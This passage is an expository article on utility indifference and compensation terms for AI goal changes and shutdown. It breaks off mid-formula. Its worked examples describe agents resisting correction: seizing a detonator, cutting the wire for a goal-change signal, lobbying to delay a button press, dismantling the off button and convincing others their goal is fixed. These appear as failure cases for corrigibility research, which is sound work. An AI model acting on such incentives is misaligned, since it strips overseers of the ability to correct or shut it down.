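# Chains of compensated goal changes and updates that refer to themselves

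## Compensating an agent for a single change of goal

Utility indifference is a family of methods for building artificial agents that neither resist nor invite a change to their own goals. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010 as a way to make an off switch work on an AI that would rather stay on, and by 2015 he had extended it to replacing one goal with another. When the change happens, these methods add a constant to the agent's score, chosen so that the agent's expected total is the same as it would have been without the change.

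A utility function assigns a number to every complete way the world could go. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities given the action, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest average. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards, usually one per time step. The difference matters little here, because the rewards along a history (the sequence of observations and actions) add up to a single number. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines a reward function as a map from complete histories to real numbers, so "score" can mean either utility or total reward.

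An agent that maximises a goal u will usually achieve more u if it keeps that goal, so it rates a future in which it has a different goal as worse. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility*, this holds even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it the other goal all along.

### The off switch

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts with a person holding a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI will foresee this and take control of the explosives or the person, with little extra difficulty. If the AI instead valued its own destruction exactly as highly as successful defection, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator. Seizing it would also add ways for the AI's plan to fail, so the AI would most likely leave it alone.

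Nobody can set that value by hand, because u may be too complicated for its designers to follow. Armstrong's solution uses the AI's own expectations. It relies on a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if it comes out 1 and does nothing if it comes out 0. The solution leaves u unchanged in the worlds where X = 0. In the worlds where X = 1, it subtracts the average of u over those worlds and adds the average of u over the X = 0 worlds. The two averages are then equal whatever u is, so the designers don't need to understand u.

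The averages have to run over worlds that share the same history up to X. The discussion of the forum version, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, includes an example of why. An AI assigns 2 to any world in which it survives or has a backup copy, and 0 to an explosion with no backup. If there is a 50% chance that a backup exists, an explosion averages 1, and a single adjustment of +1 for all histories makes it equal to survival. But if the AI then learns that it has no backup, explosion scores 0 + 1 = 1 against 2 for survival, and the AI is no longer indifferent to the detonator. With a separate adjustment for each history, the no-backup case gets +2, so explosion and survival both score 2.

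The quantity that matters is the goal value of u at a particular history h, written V_u(h). It is the expected score on u, from h on, of an agent that pursues u well and never changes goal.

### From an off switch to a change of goal

Armstrong carried the idea over to goals in a 2014 post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, and then in a workshop paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). The agent acts on u, its current goal, and a signal arrives telling it to act on v. Write u → v for the event that the change goes through, and u → u for the event that the signal arrives but the change fails. What the agent maximises throughout is an outer objective U, which Armstrong calls a meta-utility. Before the signal U equals u. After a successful change it equals

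v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u),

where E(v | u → v) is the expected score on v given that the change goes through, and likewise for the other term. The two expectations together make up the compensation term, a constant that the agent receives once, at the change.

The agent's objective is a single function over histories, although it may look as if it switches formula halfway. *Indifference utility functions*, a 2016 note by Armstrong, defines it as u on histories where nobody presses the button or the change fails, and as v plus the compensation term on histories where someone presses the button and the change succeeds.

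The subtracted term, E(v | u → v), cancels the score the agent expects from its new goal. A commenter on the 2014 post worried that an AI might manipulate its programmers into swapping a demanding goal for a trivially easy one with a very high score. Under the formula, the deduction for an easy goal equals the score the agent expects from it, so the agent gains nothing from the swap. The added term, E(u | u → u), compensates the agent for the score on u that it would have expected had the change failed; without this term, the agent would resist the change.

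When only one change is expected and a failed signal stays failed, the two expectations are V_u(h) and V_v(h), so the compensation term is V_u(h) − V_v(h). *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) similarly describes the compensation as the difference between the two expected values, by the agent's own valuation. The procedure that produces this valuation is the agent's estimator.

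For example, when the signal arrives, an agent might expect 10 if it keeps u and 4, measured by v, if it changes to v. The compensation term is then 10 − 4 = +6, so the agent expects a total of 10 whether the change succeeds or fails. Without compensation, it would have given up nearly 6 points of u to block the signal. If it had expected 25 from v, the term would have been −15 and the total would again have been 10.

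The table shows what the agent expects, before the signal comes, from a few things it might do to prepare.

| Preparation | V_u | V_v | Compensation term | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | +6 | 10 |
| Spend 1 point of u to block the signal | 9 | – | none | 9 |
| Spend 1 point of u to improve prospects for v | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gain 2 points of u by ruining prospects for v | 12 | 0 | +12 | 12 |

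The expected score equals V_u in every row. The agent therefore behaves as a pure u-maximiser before the change and as a pure v-maximiser afterwards, since adding a constant to a score does not change which action scores best. Armstrong proves this provided the scores the agent can reach are bounded. The proof extends to a sequence of changes, with a running total of past compensation included in U. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a similar result for rewards.

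Before the change, the agent acts literally as a pure u-maximiser, as if its goal would never change. Suppose it can secure 8 points of u now or 10 later, and knows that its goal will change to v in between. It waits, because the compensation term will credit it with the 10 points it would have secured without the change, but after the change it pursues v and secures no points of u.

### Why the signal must be able to fail

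The added term is an average over worlds in which the signal arrives and the change fails. If the change could never fail, those worlds would have probability zero, and the average would be zero divided by zero. Armstrong therefore passes the signal through a random device that almost always lets it through. The 2014 post suggests a failure chance of 1 in 10^100. In practice the change always happens, but the no-change branch, the hypothetical course of events in which it does not, still has a definite probability and so a definite expected score. Armstrong preferred to use a quantum measurement as the device because its probability stays constant and the AI cannot predict the result.

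Defining "no change" to mean that nobody pressed the button would be simpler, but Soares and colleagues found that a version of this definition gives the agent a reason to press the button itself. In their example, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. An agent that builds a small arm to press the button on tails expects 10, because the compensation matches the average score in the worlds with no press, and the coin landed heads in all of those.

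The random device removes the profit. If the arm presses the button after tails, the comparison is with a world where the coin also landed tails and the button was also pressed, but the device blocked the signal. That world is worth 0, so using the arm gives the agent ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching. A commenter on Armstrong's 2016 post *Double indifference is better indifference* raised a similar case, with a scheme that seemed to raise the expected score from 5.5 to 8. Armstrong attributed the increase to sloppy definitions and clarified that u → u means "pressed, but failed", which brought the expected score back to 5.5.

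A drawback of this device is that the agent acts as though the signal were sure to fail, because only the no-change branch counts before the change. It will therefore bet at any odds that it will never become a v-maximiser. Another drawback is that the no-change branch is an unusual world. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, another of Armstrong's posts, notes that people who had just watched a near-impossible failure would try again, attempt to shut the AI down, or panic. The 10 in the example is the value of u in that world, which may differ slightly from its value on an ordinary day.

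The indifferent agent acts as though the change will fail, so a designer might consider simply making it believe that. Armstrong argues against this because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and because false beliefs in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. A critic in the comments on the 2014 post disagreed, arguing that either way the designer has to pick out the event in the AI's model of the world, and the AI will make the same implausible bets. The critic seems to be right about behaviour before the change. Afterwards, an agent that believed the change was impossible has to make sense of an event it thought impossible, while the indifferent agent knew all along that the change was coming and had nothing to gain from the knowledge.

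### The draft that failed

The 2014 post reached its formula by way of a mistake, and the mistake is an easy one to repeat. Armstrong began with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and values a pound to Oxfam at a tenth of a pound to the foundation. To persuade the donor to switch to Oxfam, a third party need only give the foundation £9, since 9 plus a tenth of 10 is again 10. By analogy, the price of changing an agent's goal should be the loss that the change causes as judged by the goal it has now. In the notation above, the draft turned u into

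v + E(u | u → u) − E(u | u → v).

The last term is the score on the *old* goal that the agent will bring about while it pursues the new one.

Armstrong's test case was a new goal equal to the old one minus 10. The agent would behave identically under both goals, so the two expectations are equal and the draft compensation is zero. But the change lowers the agent's score by 10, so the agent would resist it. If the new goal were the old one plus 10, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 points to bring about the change.

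The donor keeps the old values after the deal and measures the result in the same units as before, but the agent's score after the change is in units of v. The error also occurs with goals that differ by more than a constant. In the earlier example, with V_u = 10 and V_v = 4, suppose an agent pursuing v would leave u at 1. The draft gives 4 + 10 − 1 = 13, and the agent would give up as many as 3 points to bring the change about. Subtracting E(v | u → v) instead fixes both cases, because the expected score on v then cancels, whatever scale v uses.

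### What indifference does not give

Indifference in this sense means that the agent expects neither gain nor loss from a permitted change, which is one made by the route the designers specified and therefore compensated. When a commenter objected that the AI would let a saboteur rewrite its goal, Armstrong answered that it would resist any change that bypassed the compensation, as any maximiser defends what it maximises. This protection depends entirely on specifying the route well, because the agent will not resist someone who gains access to the approved route or a programmer who makes a mistake while using it.

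The agent also has no wish to help. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as that of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Indifference is meant to meet the second requirement. Corrigibility, the broader ideal of Soares and colleagues, includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. An indifferent agent has no reason to do either. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that it need not make sure its instructions are correct.

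The agent has no reason to protect the button itself. Armstrong concedes that the agent may dismantle it for raw materials. If the parts are worth 0.01 points of u, taking them raises the expected score from 10 to 10.01, and losing the chance of a change does not lower it. By the same reasoning, the agent will not give up any expected score, however little, to keep its shutdown behaviour intact or to pass it on to agents it builds.

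Armstrong suggested keeping indifference as a base and adding a separate, adjustable preference for being corrected. This makes the agent favor correction by a known amount. If it received an extra half point for every permitted change, it would sacrifice up to half a point of u to protect the button, and up to half a point to get somebody to press it.

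## How compensation adds up over a sequence of changes

Designers who change an agent's goal once will probably want to change it again. Armstrong and Åslund (2019), in *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents*, point out that nobody is likely to get the goals right in only two tries. Other changes would be made routinely. Armstrong's post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* (2015) concerns an agent that discounts the future by 10% a year. After about 70 years, a point is worth roughly a thousandth of what it was worth at the start. By then, if the agent gives time travel a 0.1% chance of being possible, its best plan is to look for a way to travel back in time. Armstrong's fix is to rewrite the goal so that the past counts for little, compensate the agent for the change, and repeat this regularly, "maybe even continuously".

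Such an agent collects a constant compensation term at every change. The terms don't generally cancel, so it carries their sum for the rest of its life.

### The expected score from one change to the next

Call the goals u_0, u_1, u_2 and so on, and let h_i be the history at the i-th change. Write V_i(h) for the goal value of u_i at history h. Goals score complete histories, so V_i(h) includes any points of u_i that the agent has already secured. The compensation term at the i-th change is

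c_i = V_{i−1}(h_i) − V_i(h_i),

and after n changes the outer objective is

U = u_n + C_n, where C_n = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n.

C_n is the running total. In the formula of *Proper value learning through indifference* it appears as "(Past Constants)".

Just before the i-th change the agent expects V_{i−1}(h_i) + C_{i−1}. Just after it, the agent expects the value of the new goal, plus the old total, plus the new term:

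V_i(h_i) + C_{i−1} + V_{i−1}(h_i) − V_i(h_i) = V_{i−1}(h_i) + C_{i−1}.

The value of the new goal drops out, so the expected score is the same on both sides of the change.

Between two changes the running total stays fixed, but the value of the current goal, V_i(h), moves as the agent learns how things are going. The average of its possible later values equals its current value, because V_i(h) already averages over everything that might happen to an agent pursuing u_i.

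Across the whole chain, the expected score stays the same at each goal change and moves only by chance between changes, with an average movement of zero. The score expected at the start is therefore V_0(h_0), the score that an agent with an unchanging first goal would expect. Armstrong states this result in the 2015 paper, and the 2014 post suggests that it could serve as the defining property of the approach, because it means the agent cannot gain extra score by influencing its own goals.

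A commenter on the 2014 post noted that the converse also holds. If a change must leave the expected score the same, then only one value of c_i makes up the difference between V_{i−1}(h_i) and V_i(h_i). Armstrong agreed. Another commenter observed that, from the start, all the nested expectations collapse into one, the expected score on the first goal if that goal survives every opportunity to change, and asked why the rest of the formalism was needed. The collapsed expression correctly gives the agent's valuation at the start, but it contains only the first goal, so it doesn't determine what the agent should do after a change.

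### A third goal

The agent from the earlier example expects 10, measured by u, if it keeps u, and 4, measured by v, if it changes to v. The change brings a compensation term of +6. While the agent works for v, V_v rises to 7 or falls to 1 with equal probability. Its designers then change the goal to w, and V_w is 3 in either case.

| Moment | Value of current goal | Running total | Expected score |
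|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change to v | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After the change to v | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Good luck, before the change to w | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Good luck, after the change to w | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Bad luck, before the change to w | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Bad luck, after the change to w | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The term for the change to w is 7 − 3 = +4 after good luck and 1 − 3 = −2 after bad luck. The expected score ends at 13 or 7, which averages 10.

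The total therefore depends on the path. Rearranging the sum shows what it consists of:

C_n = V_0(h_0) − V_n(h_n) + L_n.

L_n is the agent's accumulated luck. It is the sum, over all the goals the agent has dropped, of each goal's value when the agent dropped it minus its value when the agent took it up. In the example, the total is 10 − 3 + 3 = 10 on the lucky path and 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 on the unlucky one. L_n averages zero if the agent's estimates are right, but biased estimates would make it drift.

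The running total can rise or fall on average. In the example, its average goes from 0 to 6 to 7 because v and w are worth less on their own scales than u was. The sum of the total and the current goal's value stays constant on average. So if every goal scores between 0 and 100, the average total stays between −100 and 100, however many changes there are.

A single path has no such limit. If an agent keeps one goal, its expected score always stays between 0 and 100. An agent whose goal changes many times keeps what it gained or lost under each goal and can gain or lose more under the next. Suppose each stretch between changes brings a gain or loss of 3, with equal odds and independently of the others. After 100 stretches, the expected score still averages 10, but its standard deviation is 30.

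Luck under an abandoned goal has to stay in the score permanently. If the designer instead reset the expected score to 10 at every change, an agent working for v and certain that its goal would change to w would end up with 10 whatever it did for v, so it would have no reason to pursue v. Keeping the +4 and the −2 in the score gives the agent a reason to pursue v while v is its goal.

### How the agent acts along the chain

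So far, this shows only that the agent's expected score stays level if it behaves well, not that it does behave well. Armstrong proved in 2015 that the agent is a pure u-maximiser before a change and a pure v-maximiser after it. The proof uses three lemmas, each about a way an agent might try to profit from a change it sees coming.

By one lemma, an agent with goal u is indifferent between changing to v and changing to w if it can choose without gaining or losing any u, because the deduction cancels whatever it expects from either. Since w could be u itself, the lemma also covers the choice of whether to change at all.

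Another lemma concerns preparation. The same deduction makes the agent indifferent between actions that make v easier or harder to achieve without affecting u.

The lemma on timing generalizes the earlier example in which the agent passed up 8 points of u now for 10 that it would never collect.

The running total plays no part in any of these cancellations, so they work at the tenth change just as they do at the first. For a whole sequence of goals Armstrong gives a single rule. At time t, with current goal u_t, the agent takes the action a that maximises

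E(u_t | a, u_t → u_t),

where u_t → u_t is the very unlikely event that the next change fails permanently. Neither the earlier goals nor the later ones appear in the rule, and neither does C_n. Nobody has to fix the sequence in advance either, as long as some rule determines the next goal when the time comes.

We can check the rule by working backwards from the end of the chain. After the last change the agent maximises u_n plus a constant, so it pursues u_n. Before that change, while its goal is still u_{n−1}, its final score will average V_{n−1}(h_n) + C_{n−1}, whatever u_n turns out to be. It therefore does best by making V_{n−1} as high as possible by the time of the change, which means acting as though u_{n−1} were permanent. The same step applies to u_{n−2}, and so on back to the start. Armstrong and Åslund use this kind of backward induction for goals that may change at every time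 step, and also find that the agent expects what it would get if its goal never changed again.

Armstrong cautions in a footnote that a world in which one particular change fails may differ from a world in which the agent's goal was never open to change, most likely because other agents care about the difference. Armstrong doesn't count this against the design, because others can penalise any agent for its motives.

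Armstrong compares this with conservation of expected evidence, a rule of Bayesian reasoning. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance and is about to learn the truth will move to 0% or 100%, but the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50%. The expected score in the three-goal example behaves the same way, going from 10 to either 13 or 7.

The goal itself is not conserved, as a commenter pointed out. An agent that treated changes of goal as evidence, and expected to hold w tomorrow, should already be acting on w today, but Armstrong's agent acts on v until the moment of the change. Armstrong accepted this and said the agent meets a weaker condition, which is that it doesn't care about changes to its moral system. The commenter's description seems better, because compensation conserves the expected score but doesn't constrain how the goals change.

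### Changing back

Designers may also undo a change. If they switch the agent from u to v and straight back again, at the same history h, the two terms are

[V_u(h) − V_v(h)] + [V_v(h) − V_u(h)] = 0.

The terms cancel exactly, whatever their size. The agent's estimates don't need to be correct, as long as it uses the same ones both times.

The compensation terms can be large. In a commenter's worked example on the 2014 post, a donor splits £10 between Oxfam and the Against Malaria Foundation, with diminishing returns to each. Under the goal v, the best split gives £9.09 to the foundation and scores about 50.45. The goal w multiplies the value of the Oxfam part by 100, so the best split gives £9.09 to Oxfam instead and scores about 504.55. Changing from v to w adds a term of about −454, and changing back immediately would add about +454. With these terms included, the donor's expected score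 stays at about 50.45 throughout.

A delayed return doesn't cancel. If the agent changes to v at history h_1 and back to u at a later history h_2, the terms add up to

[V_u(h_1) − V_u(h_2)] + [V_v(h_2) − V_v(h_1)].

The first bracket is the value lost under u while the agent pursued v. On average it cannot be negative, because V_u(h_1) was the most the agent could expect under u, and pursuing another goal can at most match it. The second bracket is the agent's luck under v, which averages zero. A delayed round trip therefore usually leaves a positive balance.

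Holtman (2020) gives a numerical example in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build 10 cars per step. Its first goal gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the sixth step, people decide they prefer electric cars and install a goal that gives −2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. Later they change their minds and restore the original goal. The agent does not interfere, because its design leaves people in control even when they may be making a mistake.

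Holtman's rewards arrive step by step, so the goal values here count only future rewards, without discounting later ones, for simplicity. After the sixth step, 19 steps remain. The petrol goal is worth 19 × 20 = 380 and the electric goal 19 × 10 = 190, so the first term is +190. If people restored the petrol goal immediately, the second term would be −190.

Suppose instead that they wait five steps. With 14 steps left, the electric goal is worth 140 and the petrol goal 280, so the second term is −140 and the running total is +50. The agent earns 120 points from its first six steps, 50 from the five electric ones and 280 from the last 14, which is 450 in total. Adding the running total of 50 gives 500, which is what 25 steps of petrol cars would have earned. The running total equals the 10 points per step that the agent gave up while it built electric cars.

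An agent with correct estimates gains nothing by persuading people to change their minds back and forth, because the net compensation it collects on each round trip only replaces points it didn't earn.

### Agents that would notice the running total

After many changes, an agent's running total of compensation may be much larger than any score it can still achieve. This makes no difference to an agent that maximises its expected score, because adding the same constant to every option leaves their order unchanged. More generally, two objectives have the same best policy if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other, as long as the policy cannot affect either number. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this fact in one of their proofs. Past compensation terms meet the condition because they are already settled.

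The argument works only if the agent's objective is linear in the score. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) makes the same point about money. If a person's utility for cash is linear, they can treat each bet in a series as if it were the only one, but otherwise their choice in the second bet depends on their winnings from the first. The agent's running total is like those past winnings, so it would affect later choices if the objective weren't linear.

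Suppose the agent that now holds w, with a total of 10 or 4, can take either 2.5 points of w for certain or a fair gamble between 0 and 6. The gamble averages 3, which is V_w.

| What the agent wants from its score | Choice with a total of 10 | Choice with a total of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The highest average | Gamble | Gamble |
| To reach a target of 9 | No preference, target already met | Gamble, its only chance |
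| The highest average, but nothing above 10 counts | No preference, cap already reached | Gamble |
| The highest average logarithm (a form of risk aversion) | Gamble | Certain 2.5 |

The agents with a target or a cap are the worrying ones, because after good luck under v they have no reason to pursue w, even though w is now their goal and nobody intended the change to make them stop acting. The risk-averse agent does pursue w, but how much risk it takes depends on how well it did under v.

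This dependence is well known in reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the record of past reward the agent's "stock". Agents that aim for a target, or that care most about their worst outcomes, generally need to know their stock as well as the state of the world to choose well. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that such an agent judges the whole distribution of returns as seen from the start, and can stay consistent with that judgement only if it knows what it has collected so far. A compensation term that arrives as reward would enter the stock like any other reward.

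Pires and colleagues also show that the stock can strongly steer behaviour. They trained a single agent on the video game Pong and had it aim for different final scores by changing only the stock. A large compensation term might therefore make such an agent start playing for a different result.

Agents with exponential utility are an exception among the risk-averse agents. Such an agent ranks its prospects by (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where X is the score and a negative λ makes the agent averse to risk. Adding a constant to X adds the same constant to this expression, so the running total again changes no choice. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that among agents that maximise the average of some continuous function of their score, only those using exponential utility or the plain average have this property. They add that agents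 with exponential utility lose it when they discount later rewards.

Even then, the usual compensation would not make an exponential agent indifferent. Suppose u offers a certain 10 and v a fair gamble between 0 and 8. The compensation term is 10 − 4 = +6, which turns v into a gamble between 6 and 14. Its average is 10, but a risk-averse agent prefers the certain 10 and will resist the change. For this agent, the designers would have to compute each term from the certain amount it values as much as the gamble, instead of from the average.

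## What "no change" means when further changes are expected

The added half of a compensation term, E(u | u → u), is the score on u that the agent expects if the signal arrives and the change fails. When no other change is coming, it equals V_u(h). When another change is coming, "the change fails" doesn't specify whether the next change fails too, and the size of the compensation depends on whether it does.

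### Three readings of a failed change

Suppose an agent works for three steps and can make 5 paperclips, 4 staples or 3 thumbtacks per step. Its first goal, u, gives one point per paperclip. After step 1 its designers will change the goal to v, which gives one point per staple, and after step 2 to w, which gives one point per thumbtack. The table shows three ways to value the branch in which the change to v fails.

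| Reading | What happens in the no-change branch | What counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The change to v fails, and so does every later change | Paperclips | 15 |
| Goal-only | The change to v fails, but the change to w goes through | Paperclips | 10 |
| Full-score | The change to v fails, but the change to w goes through | The whole outer objective, including later compensation | 15 |

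Armstrong's definitions vary on this point. *Proper value learning through indifference* describes the branch only as the case in which the goal "was left unchanged", and *Double Corrigibility*, a post from 2016, uses the phrase "remains unchanged". Either phrase could fit any row of the table. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong explicitly stipulates that the random device blocks the signal "permanently – no further transition is allowed".

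Without that stipulation, a literal calculation gives 10. If each signal passes through its own random device, the failure of one signal doesn't affect the next, which will almost certainly go through. The agent would make paperclips for two steps and thumbtacks in the third. To get 15, the designers need either a device that stays blocked once it has blocked a signal, or a calculation that also counts later compensation.

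### Why counting only the current goal fails

The goal value of v at the first change is 8, for two steps of staples. If the compensation term subtracts this 8 under every reading, it cancels the score that the agent expects from staples, and the agent's expected total equals the value in the last column of the table.

Under the goal-only reading, the term for the change to v is 10 − 8 = +2. No changes come after the change to w, so all the readings give the same term for it, 8 − 3 = +5. The agent finishes with 3 points for thumbtacks and a running total of 7, or 10 in all.

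Now suppose that during step 1 the agent can cut the wire that would carry the signal for w. With the wire cut, the agent in the no-change branch would make paperclips for all three steps, so the term for the change to v becomes 15 − 8 = +7. The agent then makes 8 staples and finishes with 8 + 7 = 15. It gains 5 by preventing the second change, so it would give up almost 5 paperclips to cut the wire.

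The agent does equally well by preventing the change to v. It then makes paperclips until the change to w, now the only change, and the compensation for that change covers all 15 paperclips. The agent loses out only if both changes go through, which is what the designers want. If the agent must give up 2 paperclips to prevent a change, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent does in step 1 | Expected score, goal-only | Expected score, permanent or full-score |
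|---|---|---|
| Makes 5 paperclips | 10 | 15 |
| Makes 3 and prevents the change to v | 13 | 13 |
| Makes 3 and prevents the change to w | 13 | 13 |

The goal-only reading compares the agent's prospects with a score that it would never receive. If the change to v fails, the agent makes 10 paperclips, then collects compensation when its goal changes to w, and ends up with 15 points. A term based on 10 therefore leaves it 5 points short.

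The shortfall grows with the length of the chain. If the agent ran for 25 steps, with a change due after each, the goal-only reading would still count 10 of a possible 125 paperclips in the no-change branch.

The same fault can appear when the designers plan only one change, because people who see a signal fail will probably send it again. If they resend it at once, an agent whose first signal failed after step 1 has only the 5 paperclips from that step. An agent with goal-only compensation would then expect 5 points if it left the button alone and 15 if it kept everyone away from the button.

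*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a definition that would catch this failure. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions stay the same when we suppose that the goal is certain to survive in some of the situations where a proper signal could change it, whichever of those situations we choose. The goal-only agent fails this test because it cuts the wire if the change to w can still go through and makes paperclips if the change can't.

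### Working back from the last change

The full-score reading seems to lead to a regress. To compute the term for the first change, the agent needs its expected score in a branch that contains a second compensation term, which refers to a branch containing a third, and so on. With ten changes ahead, each of which may go through or fail, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes to average over.

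The regress ends at the last change, because no later term enters its calculation. Write W_k(h, u) for the score that the agent expects on its outer objective at history h, leaving aside the running total, when its goal is u and k changes are still to come. With none to come, W_0(h, u) is just V_u(h). Suppose the next change, at history h′, would replace u with v. Under the full-score reading its compensation term is

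W_{k−1}(h′, u) − W_{k−1}(h′, v).

If the change goes through, the agent expects W_{k−1}(h′, v) plus this term, for a total of W_{k−1}(h′, u). If the change fails, the agent keeps u with one fewer change ahead and again expects W_{k−1}(h′, u). These expected scores are equal whatever the values of W, so the full-score agent is indifferent between the two outcomes.

Working backwards is necessary only to find the common value. When only the last change remains, the agent pursues u as though u were permanent, so W_1(h, u) = V_u(h). The last change adds zero, so the agent can ignore it. The change before it then becomes the last, and the same argument applies. Repeating this for every change gives W_k(h, u) = V_u(h), which is the permanent reading.

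In the paperclip example, if the change to v fails, only the change to w is left, and its compensation term is 15 − 3 = +12. The agent then expects 3 points for thumbtacks plus 12 in compensation, 15 in total, the same as if it had made paperclips throughout.

The two branches give the same numbers, but the events in them differ. The agent makes 15 paperclips in the permanent branch, and 10 paperclips and 3 thumbtacks in the full-score branch, where compensation makes up the difference.

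The commenter on the 2014 post in effect replaced the full-score reading with the permanent one by collapsing all the nested expectations into one. Designers can do the same by computing compensation directly from goal values, as Armstrong and Åslund do, and as Holtman does in the car-factory design.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) gives a practical reason to prefer goal values. In a simulated car factory, the agent can predict with certainty when people will press the button that changes its goal, so the expected score given that nobody presses it is undefined, just as it is when a signal can never fail. When Holtman's simulator used zero for the undefined value, the agent spent resources on lobbying to delay the press at all five levels of lobbying power compared. Holtman replaced that value with the score that an agent with the old goal and no link to the button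 would get, starting from the situation at the moment of the press, and the agent stopped lobbying.

Such an agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when the press will come, and in some corner cases this prediction affects what the agent does. Holtman therefore warns that it is not quite accurate to say the agent believes the press will never come.

The subtracted half of the compensation term should also assume that the agent keeps its new goal to the end. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat a single change in a run of fixed length, and subtract the score that the agent's own policy will earn on the new goal, which is V_v(h) when there is only one change. But if a second change is coming, the agent's own policy stops making staples after step 2, so a designer who reused the definition unchanged would subtract 4 instead of 8. The term for the change to v would be 15 − 4 = +11, the term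 for w would still be +5, and the agent would finish with 3 + 16 = 19. It would give up as many as 4 points to make sure the second change happened. Subtracting the value of an agent that keeps v to the end restores the total to 15.

### Chains with no last change

If designers can go on changing the goal forever, there is no last change to work back from. The goal values may also not be finite. An agent that makes 5 paperclips per step forever has an infinite V_u, and the value for an agent that makes staples forever is infinite too, so the compensation term would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

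Armstrong and Åslund avoid this by assuming either a finite number of steps or bounded rewards with a discount rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point one step later counts for 0.9 as much, so 5 paperclips per step forever are worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. Holtman starts from an agent with no steps left, adds steps one at a time, and then lets their number grow without limit. If no reward exceeds B and the discount factor is γ, everything after the first n steps is worth at most Bγⁿ / (1 − γ). For the paperclips, everything after the first hundred steps is worth about a thousandth of a point, so the agent could stop calculating there and get nearly the same goal values.

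A single bound has to hold for all the goals. Suppose the goal changes after every step, the first goal gives 5 points per step, and each later goal gives twice as many as the one before. Each goal has a finite value (50 for the first, 100 for the second, and so on), but no single bound covers them all. At the first change the agent receives a term of 50 − 100 = −50 and then earns 10, a net of −40. At the second it receives −100 and earns 20, a net of −80. Each deduction offsets future points that the agent won't collect, because its goal will change again.

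In this chain, the discounted points collected so far and those still expected always add up to 50. But after the step that follows the tenth change, the agent has collected about −16,000 and expects about 16,000 more. Both figures grow in magnitude without limit as the chain continues, so the score over the whole history has no finite value. If the goals share a common bound, the discount shrinks the expected remainder towards zero, and the collected points approach 50.

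When goals score complete histories without discounting, a common bound on the scores doesn't guarantee that the total settles over an endless chain of changes. If luck under each goal moves the agent's expected score up or down by 3, the movement after the hundredth change is as large as the one after the first. The total never settles, so the agent's outer objective assigns no number to an endless history. Bounded scores, which Armstrong's 2015 proof assumes, are enough when the chain ends.

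A similar regress arises in *Double indifference is better indifference*, where Armstrong defines the compensation for each change to the agent's estimator in terms of all later compensation. Armstrong points out that the definition isn't circular, because each term depends only on later ones, and that the terms converge when, for example, goals are bounded and the number of possible changes is finite.

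### When other people react to the failure

The backward argument assumes that an agent whose next change has failed is equivalent to one whose goal never changes. Armstrong cautioned that other agents may care about the difference. Suppose the paperclip agent's wire supplier offers a discount to any customer it knows will still be making paperclips in step 3, and the discount raises output from 5 paperclips per step to 6.

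An agent whose goal was never open to change gets the discount from the start and makes 18 paperclips. If a device permanently blocks all changes after step 1, and the supplier learns of it, the agent gets the discount for the last two steps and makes 5 + 6 + 6 = 17. If only the change to v fails, the supplier still expects the change to w, so it gives no discount in step 2. At the change to w, the compensation term counts 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 for an agent that keeps u to the end, because the supplier would offer the discount once that change had failed too.

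So the permanent reading gives 17 and the full-score reading gives 16. Under the permanent reading, the agent would give up as much as 1 paperclip to ensure that the signal for v arrives, because without it the agent would still face the change to w and expect only 16. The full-score reading removes this incentive, because the agent expects 16 whether or not the signal arrives.

Under either reading, however, the agent would expect even more, 18, if it could convince the supplier before starting work that nobody could change its goal. Armstrong is right that others can penalise any agent for its motives, but this supplier penalises the openness to change that the designers built in, which gives the agent a reason to remove that openness.

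## Goals that can change at every time step

A compensation term needs only two goal values, so an agent can calculate one at every time step, whether or not anyone has changed its goal. If the goal is the same as before, the two values are equal and the term is zero. Designers don't have to decide in advance how many changes there will be or when. Armstrong and Åslund and Holtman each published a design that works this way. Both designs give reward at each step, so V_u(h) here counts only the reward still to come, and a factor γ discounts each later step.

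### A goal set by switches

Armstrong and Åslund wrote their formulas for several agents, but a single agent is enough to show how they work. The world contains some yes-or-no variables, such as buttons or levers, and b_t stands for their settings at time t. A fixed table assigns a goal to each combination of settings, so three buttons can select among eight goals. The agent always sees the settings and therefore knows its current goal, u_t.

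The agent chooses an action at time t and sees the result at time t + 1, when somebody may already have moved a lever. The design scores the action by u_t, the goal that the agent had when it chose. Otherwise an agent that made 5 paperclips just before its goal changed to staples would earn nothing for them. Write r_t for this reward and V_t(h) for the goal value of u_t. The compensation term at time t is

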